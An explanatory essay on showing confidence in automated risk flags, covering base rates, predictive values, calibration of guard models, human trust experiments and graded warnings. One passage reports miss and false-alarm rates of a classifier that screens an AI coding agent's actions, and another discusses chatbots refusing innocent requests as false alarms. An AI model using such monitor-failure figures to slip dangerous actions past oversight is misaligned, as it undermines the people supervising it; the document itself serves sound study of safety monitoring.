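# How automated systems should show their confidence when flagging content as risky

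## What a flag tells people and what it leaves out

A flag marks an item that an automated classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has judged possibly risky. The item can be a video that looks computer-generated, a question typed to a chatbot, or a command that an AI agent is about to run. Every flag is uncertain, because classifiers flag some harmless items and miss some harmful ones. The system's designers have to choose how much of that uncertainty to show, and to whom. Cockpit and vehicle alarms raised the same problem long before chatbots, so much of the vocabulary and most of the older experiments come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

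### Labels, refusals and alerts

Labels on AI-generated content are the most public case. In May 2026, YouTube began applying them automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not disclosed, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. A viewer wants to know whether the scene happened. The flagged creator already knows how the video was made, and sees the label as either correct or a false accusation. Creators can change a label they think is wrong, except in a few cases, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools.

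When a chatbot refuses a request as dangerous, usually only the person who made the request sees the refusal. The judgement behind it is often close. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the line between benign and harmful uses "can be subtle". Someone who asked an innocent question already knows it was innocent, so they learn only about the system from the refusal.

Alerts go to a reviewer, who judges flagged items or approves an automated system's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them, a form of alert fatigue. Anthropic then added a classifier that judges the riskier actions in the user's place. Claude Code asks the user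 only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This became the default setting on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

The classifier gives each item a score. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, nine in ten items that score 0.9 are risky. Otherwise, the proportion may differ. The designer picks a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores above it. A reader who sees only the flag knows that the score was above the threshold, but not by how much.

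Signal detection theory, the standard framework for describing how well a person or machine picks out signals from noise, divides results into four outcomes: hits (risky items with a flag), false alarms (safe items with a flag), misses (risky items without a flag) and correct rejections (safe items without a flag). The hit rate is the share of risky items the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe items it flags.

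Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate requires a classifier that better separates risky items from safe ones. This is why Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, treat an alarm's threshold and its sensitivity as different properties. They note that designers usually set the threshold low on the assumption that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

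Anthropic's figures for a working product show the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second stage, which reasoned about whatever the first had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage improves the judgement as well as shifting the threshold, but the company still accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions. The 17% comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

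### Why most flags for a rare risk are wrong

A reader who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, and neither rate gives that probability. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are risky. For example, a classifier with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% might screen 10,000 items, of which 1% are risky.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
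| Risky | 95 hits | 5 misses | 100 |
| Safe | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flags, 95 are right. That share, 16%, is the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that really are safe: 9,405 of 9,410, or 99.95%. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the general formulas are

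positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

negative predictive value = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

Accuracy is a nearly useless way to describe a flag for a rare risk. A vendor could truthfully advertise this classifier as 95% accurate, because it sorts 9,500 of the 10,000 items correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

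Real base rates differ enormously between settings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. AI-generated posts are anything but rare. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, put them at about 20% of social media and twice that on the professional network LinkedIn, as reported by Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*. Those figures are themselves counts from a detector, so they are only a rough guide to the true base rates. The same imaginary classifier, with its 95% and 5%, would perform as follows across that range:

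| Base rate | Share of items flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.9% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1% | 6% | 16% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 20% | 23% | 83% | 1 in 77 |
| 40% | 41% | 93% | 1 in 30 |

As a risk becomes more common, a flag is more likely to be right, and a missing flag is more likely to be a mistake. On a site full of AI-generated text, the lack of an AI label is weaker evidence that a person wrote the post than it would be elsewhere. When the risk is rare, a better classifier helps only if it very rarely flags safe items. Suppose 0.05% of messages are risky and the classifier catches 95% of them. For half its flags to be right, it could flag only about one in 2,100 safe messages.

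The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's pipeline. If one in a thousand of the actions it checks were dangerous, it would block about 8 actions correctly and 40 by mistake in every 10,000. Only 17% of its blocks would be correct, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If one in a hundred were dangerous, 68% of its blocks would be correct.

Viewers and reviewers need the predictive value. The person flagged has more reason to care about the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, someone who writes a hundred posts without AI should expect about five wrong labels, however trustworthy the labels are on average. In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, Hutchinson (2026) raises this worry about the automatic labels the social network X was testing in November 2026.

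A flag with a low predictive value can still be useful. If a flag is right 16% of the time, with 495 false alarms for 95 hits, acting on it is worthwhile when missing a real danger does more than about five times as much harm as acting needlessly. A weak flag can justify showing a helpline number, because showing it to someone who does not need it does little harm. Refusing an innocent person does more harm, so a refusal needs a more reliable flag.

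### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people respond to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a flag, and reliance is treating an item as safe because it has no flag. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested this distinction. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that, in principle, compliance should depend only on positive predictive value and reliance only on negative predictive value. In the example with 590 flags, a reader should treat each flag as a reason to look closer and the absence of a flag as very nearly proof that an item is safe.

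False alarms mainly make people less likely to respond to an alert (compliance), which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Misses make people less willing to trust the alarm's silence (reliance), so they begin to check everything themselves. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) saw both effects when they recorded where people looked during simulated drone flights. People watched the ground less when the aid was prone to misses, and they were slower to turn to the system gauges after an alert when it was prone to false alarms.

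If compliance and reliance were wholly separate, a designer could accept more false alarms and lose only compliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to hold a drifting target steady while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students with a faulty alarm which kind of error to expect.

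Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41), while students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69. Surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone alarm never missed a failure, so students had no reason to look at the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet in the seconds before any alarm, their joystick error averaged 243, compared with at most 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm.

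Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses, or that the number of interruptions is to blame. Results from Wiczorek and colleagues count against the first explanation. Their 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a target, with a red or green cue before every image and feedback after every answer, so misses were as visible as false alarms. The asymmetry remained even so. When only 75% of red cues were right, students stopped relying on the green ones, although 90% of those were correct. Making the green cues less trustworthy had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones, though with about 15 people in each condition, this is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Both experiments suggest that compliance and reliance are distinct responses, and that false alarms harm both while misses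 mainly harm reliance.

Wickens and Colcombe's results seem to conflict with this. When they lowered the threshold of a collision alert for student pilots, the pilots complied less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at their main flying task. The accuracy of the alerts may explain the difference. Lowering the threshold cut misses from 10 to 4 and raised false alarms from 10 to 16 per 80 aircraft, so the share of correct alerts fell only from 78% to 72%. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid was right 56% of the time. Trading misses for false alarms seems to do little harm while most alarms are still true.

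When a risk is rare, most alarms are false, and the experiments give limited guidance on this case. In all three, about half the events were real, compared with 1% in the worked example and far less in chatbot traffic, and none of the students worked with an alarm that was right only one time in six.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator with different collision-warning systems. Two of the systems were right in only 5 of 17 alarms (29%), but they made different kinds of mistakes. One sounded at random, while the other's needless warnings had a visible cause, such as a vehicle parking ahead. The random alarms lowered trust and compliance, while the understandable ones encouraged both. The four outcomes count both kinds of mistake as "false alarms", so they leave out this difference. The labels that X was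 testing give the reason for the flag, which might help viewers in the same way and gives creators something specific to dispute.

### What the designer can choose

A designer who cannot improve the classifier can still decide how much detail to show about its confidence. The system can show a number, a graded warning with levels that stand for different probabilities, or the same warning for everything over the threshold. A number or graded warning gives people some of the information that a single warning leaves out, provided that the probabilities are accurate and people can use them.

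The designer also decides where the flag appears. YouTube puts its label directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on short ones, but it puts the disclosure for animated or slightly altered material in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

A system may also act on a flag without telling the person affected. This is silent action, and the same action can be silent for some people but not for others. In December 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content whose creators had not disclosed that it was AI-generated (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Meta notifies the creator, who can add the disclosure or ask for a review, but it does not notify the people who would otherwise have come across the post.

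The information in a flag and what happens after it affect where the threshold should be set, because they determine how disruptive a false alarm is. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so a mistaken block leads to one retry and the user may never know about it. Anthropic notes that a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks if every mistaken block ended the session.

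## Which measure of confidence to show

A designer who wants to show confidence as a number can use the classifier's raw score, the probability that this item is risky, the share of all flags that are right, or the share of all the system's decisions that are right. For the same flag, one of these numbers can be 90% and another 8%.

### Calibration, accuracy and raw scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration for a classifier that gives each item a predicted category *Ŷ* and a confidence *P̂*. If *Y* is the true category, the classifier is perfectly calibrated when

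Pr(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

This puts the earlier definition into symbols, with confidence in a prediction taking the place of the probability that an item is risky.

Calibration is different from accuracy. On a site where 20% of posts are AI-generated, a program that gives every post a 20% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell one post from another. Classifiers also commonly separate risky items from safe ones very well but give them the wrong probabilities. Besides calibration, useful confidence needs discrimination, meaning that it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 means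 perfect separation.

A raw score may look like a probability without behaving like one. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) left commercial moderation services out of its tests because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". It tested guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. To get a probability from a guard model, researchers take the weights it gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word and rescale them to add up to one. The resulting numbers can still be useless for showing doubt. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a 2026 comparison of guard models, one model that wrote out its reasoning before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so showing them to a reviewer would add almost nothing to the flag.

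### Measuring and correcting calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot the share that were right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

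ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 500 predictions with about 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 500 with about 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 10%.

The usual corrections use examples with known answers to adjust the classifier's output, without changing the classifier itself. Most adjust the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, while 50% stays at 50%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it is more flexible but also more likely to fit chance patterns in the examples. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025),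 in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied isotonic regression to a rain-forecasting model and cut its ECE from 8.9% to 0.8%, with almost no change in accuracy.

These methods only rescale the scores, so they can't add discrimination. If a guard gives the same score to a clear case and a doubtful one, the two will still have the same score after correction.

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training objective by becoming more confident. Some later designs avoided the problem, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites two families of image classifiers that are both accurate and well calibrated.

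Guard models have had the same trouble. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. On requests written to get around safeguards, a guard called WildGuard classified very well but had an ECE of 34.9%. Among newer guards, the most accurate are still not always the best calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of the strongest classifiers it compares have less reliable confidence than LLaDA-Guard, whose average ECE was 8.75%. The comparison of reasoning guards also includes one that gives its verdict directly, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

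*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators. Most were small and several generations old, and all six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature to each model cut its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. The confidence that models stated when asked was also better calibrated than the probability calculated from the weights they gave to possible words. Overconfidence therefore looks fairly easy to fix, as long as the live items resemble the examples used to fit the temperature.

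### Why a calibrated score fails when the base rate changes

Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for calibration come from the same distribution as the items the classifier will later process. This assumption usually fails for rare risks, because test sets contain a far higher share of risky items than real traffic does. About half of Hu's test data are harmful. That balance is sensible for comparing models, since a model can't do well by flagging everything or nothing, but it makes the resulting probabilities wrong in almost any other setting.

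Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on data that are half risky, and it gives a post a 90% probability of being risky, or odds of 9 to 1. Because risky and safe posts were equally common in the data, these odds mean that the post's features are nine times as common among risky posts as among safe ones. On a site where 1% of posts are risky, the odds before looking at the post are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

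The general formula, with *b* for the base rate in the calibration data and *b*′ for the base rate in use, is

new odds = stated odds × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

and the probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. For a detector calibrated on half-risky data, the correction works out as follows:

| Base rate in use | A stated 90% should be | A stated 99% should be |
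|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 40% | 86% | 99% |

Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in the base rate, because the change adds a constant to the log-odds and temperature scaling only multiplies them. For example, if the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, a detector's score of 50% should become 1%, but temperature scaling leaves it at 50%. Platt scaling can make this correction because it also adds a constant.

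Hu's results show how large the effect could be for a real model. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items. Its confidence was off by 3 points on harmful items and 73 points on harmless ones, and its overall ECE was 37% on data with equal numbers of both. If 99% of items were harmless and the model handled them the same way, the error would be about 72 points.

The formula assumes that only the mix of items has changed, but in practice the items themselves change too. Some of Hu's harmless examples come from a test designed to look dangerous, and ordinary harmless messages should be easier to classify. *UniGuard* (2026) also reports that an uncalibrated guard's confidence was not stable across kinds of input, so a threshold tuned in one setting might not be valid in another. The safest method is to label a random sample of live traffic and calibrate on that. For very rare risks, this requires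 a lot of labeling, because at a base rate of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five risky ones.

### Predictive values, success rates and hit rates

When a system has no trustworthy probability for each item, its designer can still publish figures about its overall record. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which figures help. Their 60 participants, all students, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while watching for people in photographs from simulated drones. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it found someone. Participants could trust it or switch to the photographs to check, but they could see only one display at a time, so they lost points on the joystick task when they checked.

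Each participant worked with a less reliable detector and a more reliable one, for 50 rounds each, and about 30% of rounds contained a threat. Three groups received different but accurate descriptions of the same detectors. For the less reliable detector, the first group learned the predictive values, meaning how often its alerts (54%) and its silences (92%) were correct. The second group learned only that it was right 74% of the time overall. The third learned its hit rate, the share of threats it flagged (87%), and its correct rejection rate, the share of safe rounds in which it stayed silent (69%).

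| What participants knew | Left silence unchecked, less reliable detector | Left silence unchecked, more reliable detector | Total score, less reliable | Total score, more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

The group given hit and correct rejection rates did worst. They found threats about as well as the others, but they checked far more often than necessary and lost points on the joystick task. Knowing the predictive values led people to rely on the absence of an alarm about as much as was warranted.

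The likely explanation is that participants could not easily turn a hit rate into a predictive value without the base rate, which Du and colleagues did not give them. The experiment therefore does not show whether hit rates would do less harm if shown with the base rate.

The kind of figure had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the detector or on how often they reported a threat without checking. Several participants said the joystick task was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs, which may have hidden a difference in how they responded to alerts.

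Showing the overall success rate led to nearly as high a total score as showing the predictive values. This result probably depends on threats being common. When a risk is rare, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a flag is correct, as in the earlier screening example.

The positive predictive value is the same for every flag, so it cannot distinguish an item that barely passed the threshold from one far above it. Calibrated probabilities for each item show this difference, and their average over all flagged items equals the positive predictive value. If the probabilities stay calibrated on live data, they are better to show. Otherwise, a count of how many recent flags were correct is less precise but easier to defend.

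### Numbers, words and visual cues

People tend to read low and middling confidence percentages as higher than stated. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, knowing only its stated confidence. A model fitted to their choices suggests that they at first treated a confidence of 50% as about 65%. The model's average values imply that they treated 10% as nearly 30% but took 90% roughly as stated.

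Researchers who study gambling and risk have found a similar distortion for small probabilities. According to prospect theory, which describes how people make choices under risk, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the parameter value that Nizri and colleagues use for Americans, people weigh an 8% chance as if it were about 14%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 79%. A truthful "8%" on a flag may therefore worry people more than it should, though still far less than a false "90%".

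Frequencies may be easier to use. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reasoned more accurately from counts, such as 8 in 100, than from probabilities. A count also usefully prompts readers to ask what the 100 refers to. For a flag, it should refer to 100 similar flagged items, a point that hit rates obscure.

Words such as "likely" are quicker to read than numbers but less precise, since "likely" can mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used high, medium and low confidence in their experiment because they considered categories easier to interpret. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium, and they take this as a reason to avoid percentages. But the disagreement is at least as much a problem for words, because a reader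 who sees only "high" cannot know which number the designer had in mind. Printing the number beside the word would remove the ambiguity. The experiment did not compare words with percentages, so it cannot show which works better.

Hedged sentences can help. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to over-rely on an AI's answers and made their own answers more accurate.

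Visual cues have a mixed record, and the details seem to matter. Du and colleagues review two examples from military simulations. In one, people used an aid for telling friend from foe more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its identification, or showed reliability as a random mesh. In the other, rings around sonar returns showed how likely each return was to be a target but did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

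Do and Geyer had 148 participants answer questions using short AI-written biographies. Some saw the false parts highlighted in orange, while others saw versions with those parts removed or replaced by vaguer statements. People trusted the AI more when it removed the false parts or made them vaguer, and they rated the answers no worse. But human annotators had identified the errors, so removing them made the text more accurate. An automatic detector would sometimes remove true statements, and readers could not recover them. The higher trust in this study is therefore a weak reason to hide uncertainty about a flag.

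### Does showing confidence lead to fitting trust?

The main argument for showing confidence is that people will trust a system when it is likely to be right and doubt it when it is likely to be wrong. For this to work, the system's confidence must match how reliable each judgement is, and people must read that confidence correctly and act on it. If the aim is better decisions, people must also have relevant information that the system lacks. Otherwise they can only follow the system or replace its judgement with a worse one.

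Besides being calibrated, a confidence measure needs to discriminate, meaning that it separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this by asking 110 people which of four colours had the most dots in a short animation. People gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. On their own they were right 55% of the time. Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence discriminated. After seeing the AI's answers, people were right 67% of the time when its confidence didn't discriminate at all and 78% when it discriminated almost perfectly. A fifth version was right only 55% of the time, the same as people on their own, but its confidence discriminated almost perfectly. It also brought people to 78%, so it helped them more than the more accurate version whose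 confidence didn't discriminate.

Real guards' confidence does help separate their correct verdicts from their wrong ones. In the comparison of reasoning guards, the guard that gave its verdict directly was wrong on 17.2% of cases. When it referred the half it was least sure about to someone else, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%. Hu found that such referral helped every model, by varying amounts.

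Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. After the advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the reverse was true. The researchers call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but the conditions differ in discrimination. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a real system would produce a mixture of both conditions, and the benefit would fall between the two.

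Most people fail to notice when an AI's confidence is wrong, at least without feedback. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (matching its accuracy) or 80% (overconfident), depending on the group. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was too low. People adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when its confidence matched its accuracy, and 40% when it was underconfident. Their accuracy improved by 11.9 points with matching confidence, but by only 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

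Warning people did not solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave feedback after each practice task. About three quarters now recognised the mismatch. They followed less bad advice from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve overall. A notice that a system tends to be overconfident seems to lower trust in all its judgements, including the correct ones.

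People can learn to adjust for an AI's overconfidence themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, participants were told after each of 50 trials whether the AI had been right. Those with an overconfident AI improved from 55% to 87% accuracy, about the same final level as those with an accurate one. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of people failed to learn the new meaning. The conditions were very favourable, though, because feedback was immediate and the confidence separated right from wrong so well that an ideal observer could have scored 97%. Someone who sees a label on a video rarely finds out whether it was correct. A reviewer may find out more often, so practice with feedback is more realistic for reviewers than for the public.

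Nizri and colleagues found that replacing a model's original probabilities with calibrated ones changed neither people's trust nor how closely their decisions followed the predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor event. In the other, 175 people decided on loans after seeing predictions of repayment. However, the original models were only about 9 and 6 percentage points off on average, and people answered on five-point scales, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

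Distorting the calibrated probabilities to offset the way people misread them did change decisions, which then followed the predictions more closely. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system reports 90% when the real figure is 80%. Nizri and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results for the city photographs, where overconfidence did harm. Exaggeration probably helps when people are ignoring good advice and hurts when they are already following bad advice. Its effect is also likely to fade, because people who got feedback quickly learned to discount an overconfident AI. In an accusation, such as labeling a post as probably AI-generated, an inflated number would also be unfair to the person accused.

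Other evidence is mixed on whether people act on the confidence an AI shows. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing an AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In a question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A modest probability shown next to a long, fluent justification may therefore have little effect.

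Showing a system's confidence may not improve decisions unless people know something the system does not. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone's income was above a certain level, with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence led them to follow its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low. Their decisions were no more accurate, though, because the cases the model was unsure about were also hard for people.

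This suggests that a probability will help some readers more than others. A reviewer who can look up an account's history or ask a colleague has information that the classifier lacked, and can use low confidence to decide where to apply it. A viewer looking at a realistic video usually has no more information than the detector did. The creator doesn't need help judging the video, but the probability might help them decide whether an appeal is worth the effort.

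Even readers who know no more than the system about an item may know more about the consequences of a mistake. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who might well move it indoors for a 30% chance of rain. A forecast that gave only the more likely outcome, "no rain", wouldn't help them. Similarly, a journalist about to publish a video may want to investigate if there is a 10% chance that it is fake, while someone scrolling past it may not care even at 60%. Showing the probability lets each of them set their own threshold instead of relying on the one the designer chose for a flag.

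## Graded warnings compared with a single warning

A designer who does not want to show a probability for every item can still use a graded warning, which sorts flagged items into levels by how likely they are to be risky. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this design in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), and human-factors researchers call it a likelihood alarm.

A graded warning system usually keeps the existing threshold and adds a higher one. Items above the higher threshold get an alarm, and items between the two get a milder warning. The classifier and the total number of flags stay the same. Suppose a system flags 68 items in 100, and 29 of those flags (43%) are right. A higher threshold might pick out 16 alarms, of which 14 are right (88%), and leave 52 warnings, of which 15 are right (29%). Researchers in Berlin used these numbers in several of the experiments that follow.

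### Probability and severity

"Probably harmful" is easily confused with "very harmful". Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, says the filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. They block content based on that probability, not on severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. Google Cloud's filters also give a separate severity score with four levels, according to its *Safety and content filters*, and content can score high on one measure and low on the other.

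Researchers sometimes blur the likelihood of a danger with its severity. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, describe likelihood alarms as showing both how likely an alert is to be valid and how hazardous conditions may be. Amber and red lights can cause the same confusion, since people may take red to mean a worse danger when the designer meant a more certain one.

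### When a warning is worth acting on

Probability and severity do different jobs in a decision. If an item has probability *p* of being risky, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm), and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss). Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss))

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, uses the same rule in the form 1/(1 + β), where a miss is β times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for acting is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad.

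Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. Approving a genuine payment earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. The bank needs the severity of a missed fraud to set the threshold and the probability of fraud to compare against it, so a scale that blends the two is no use for either purpose.

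The rule also weakens the case for graded warnings. Someone who can only act or not act, and who knows how bad each kind of mistake would be, needs only one threshold. They would respond the same way to any two levels on the same side of it, so distinguishing between those levels doesn't help them.

A middle level is more useful when there is a third option, such as checking. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out when to send a case for manual review, on the assumption that review has a fixed cost and is always right. Review is then the cheapest choice when

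*C*(review) / *C*(miss) < *p* < 1 − *C*(review) / *C*(false alarm)

For example, suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 9 and a review as 0.3. The best policy is then to ignore items with less than about a 3% chance of being risky, review those between 3% and 70%, and act at once on anything higher. If a review counts as 0.9 or more, the review range disappears and a single threshold of 10% is best. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the review range.

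### How people respond to one level and to two

People do not follow the cost rule very closely. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) distinguishes two patterns. In "extreme responding", people answer every alarm or none, as the rule recommends. In "probability matching", they answer alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Matching leads to more wrong decisions. For example, if 80% of alarms are right and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, someone who answers every alarm makes the right decision 80% of the time, compared with 68% for someone who answers a random 80% of them.

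Which pattern people adopt depends on how often the alarm is right. In one experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% when half the alarms were right to 90% when nine in ten were. Splitting a mediocre alarm into two levels can therefore make one level reliable enough for people to follow every time, a benefit the cost rule leaves out.

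Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared single and graded warnings with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and placed orders for supplies while an automatic inspection flagged containers that might be faulty, and they decided which ones to repair. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) summarises how participants responded when they had no information except the alert. With a single alarm that was right 43% of the time, they responded to about 70% of alarms. With two levels, they responded to 99% of the alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and 31% of the warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

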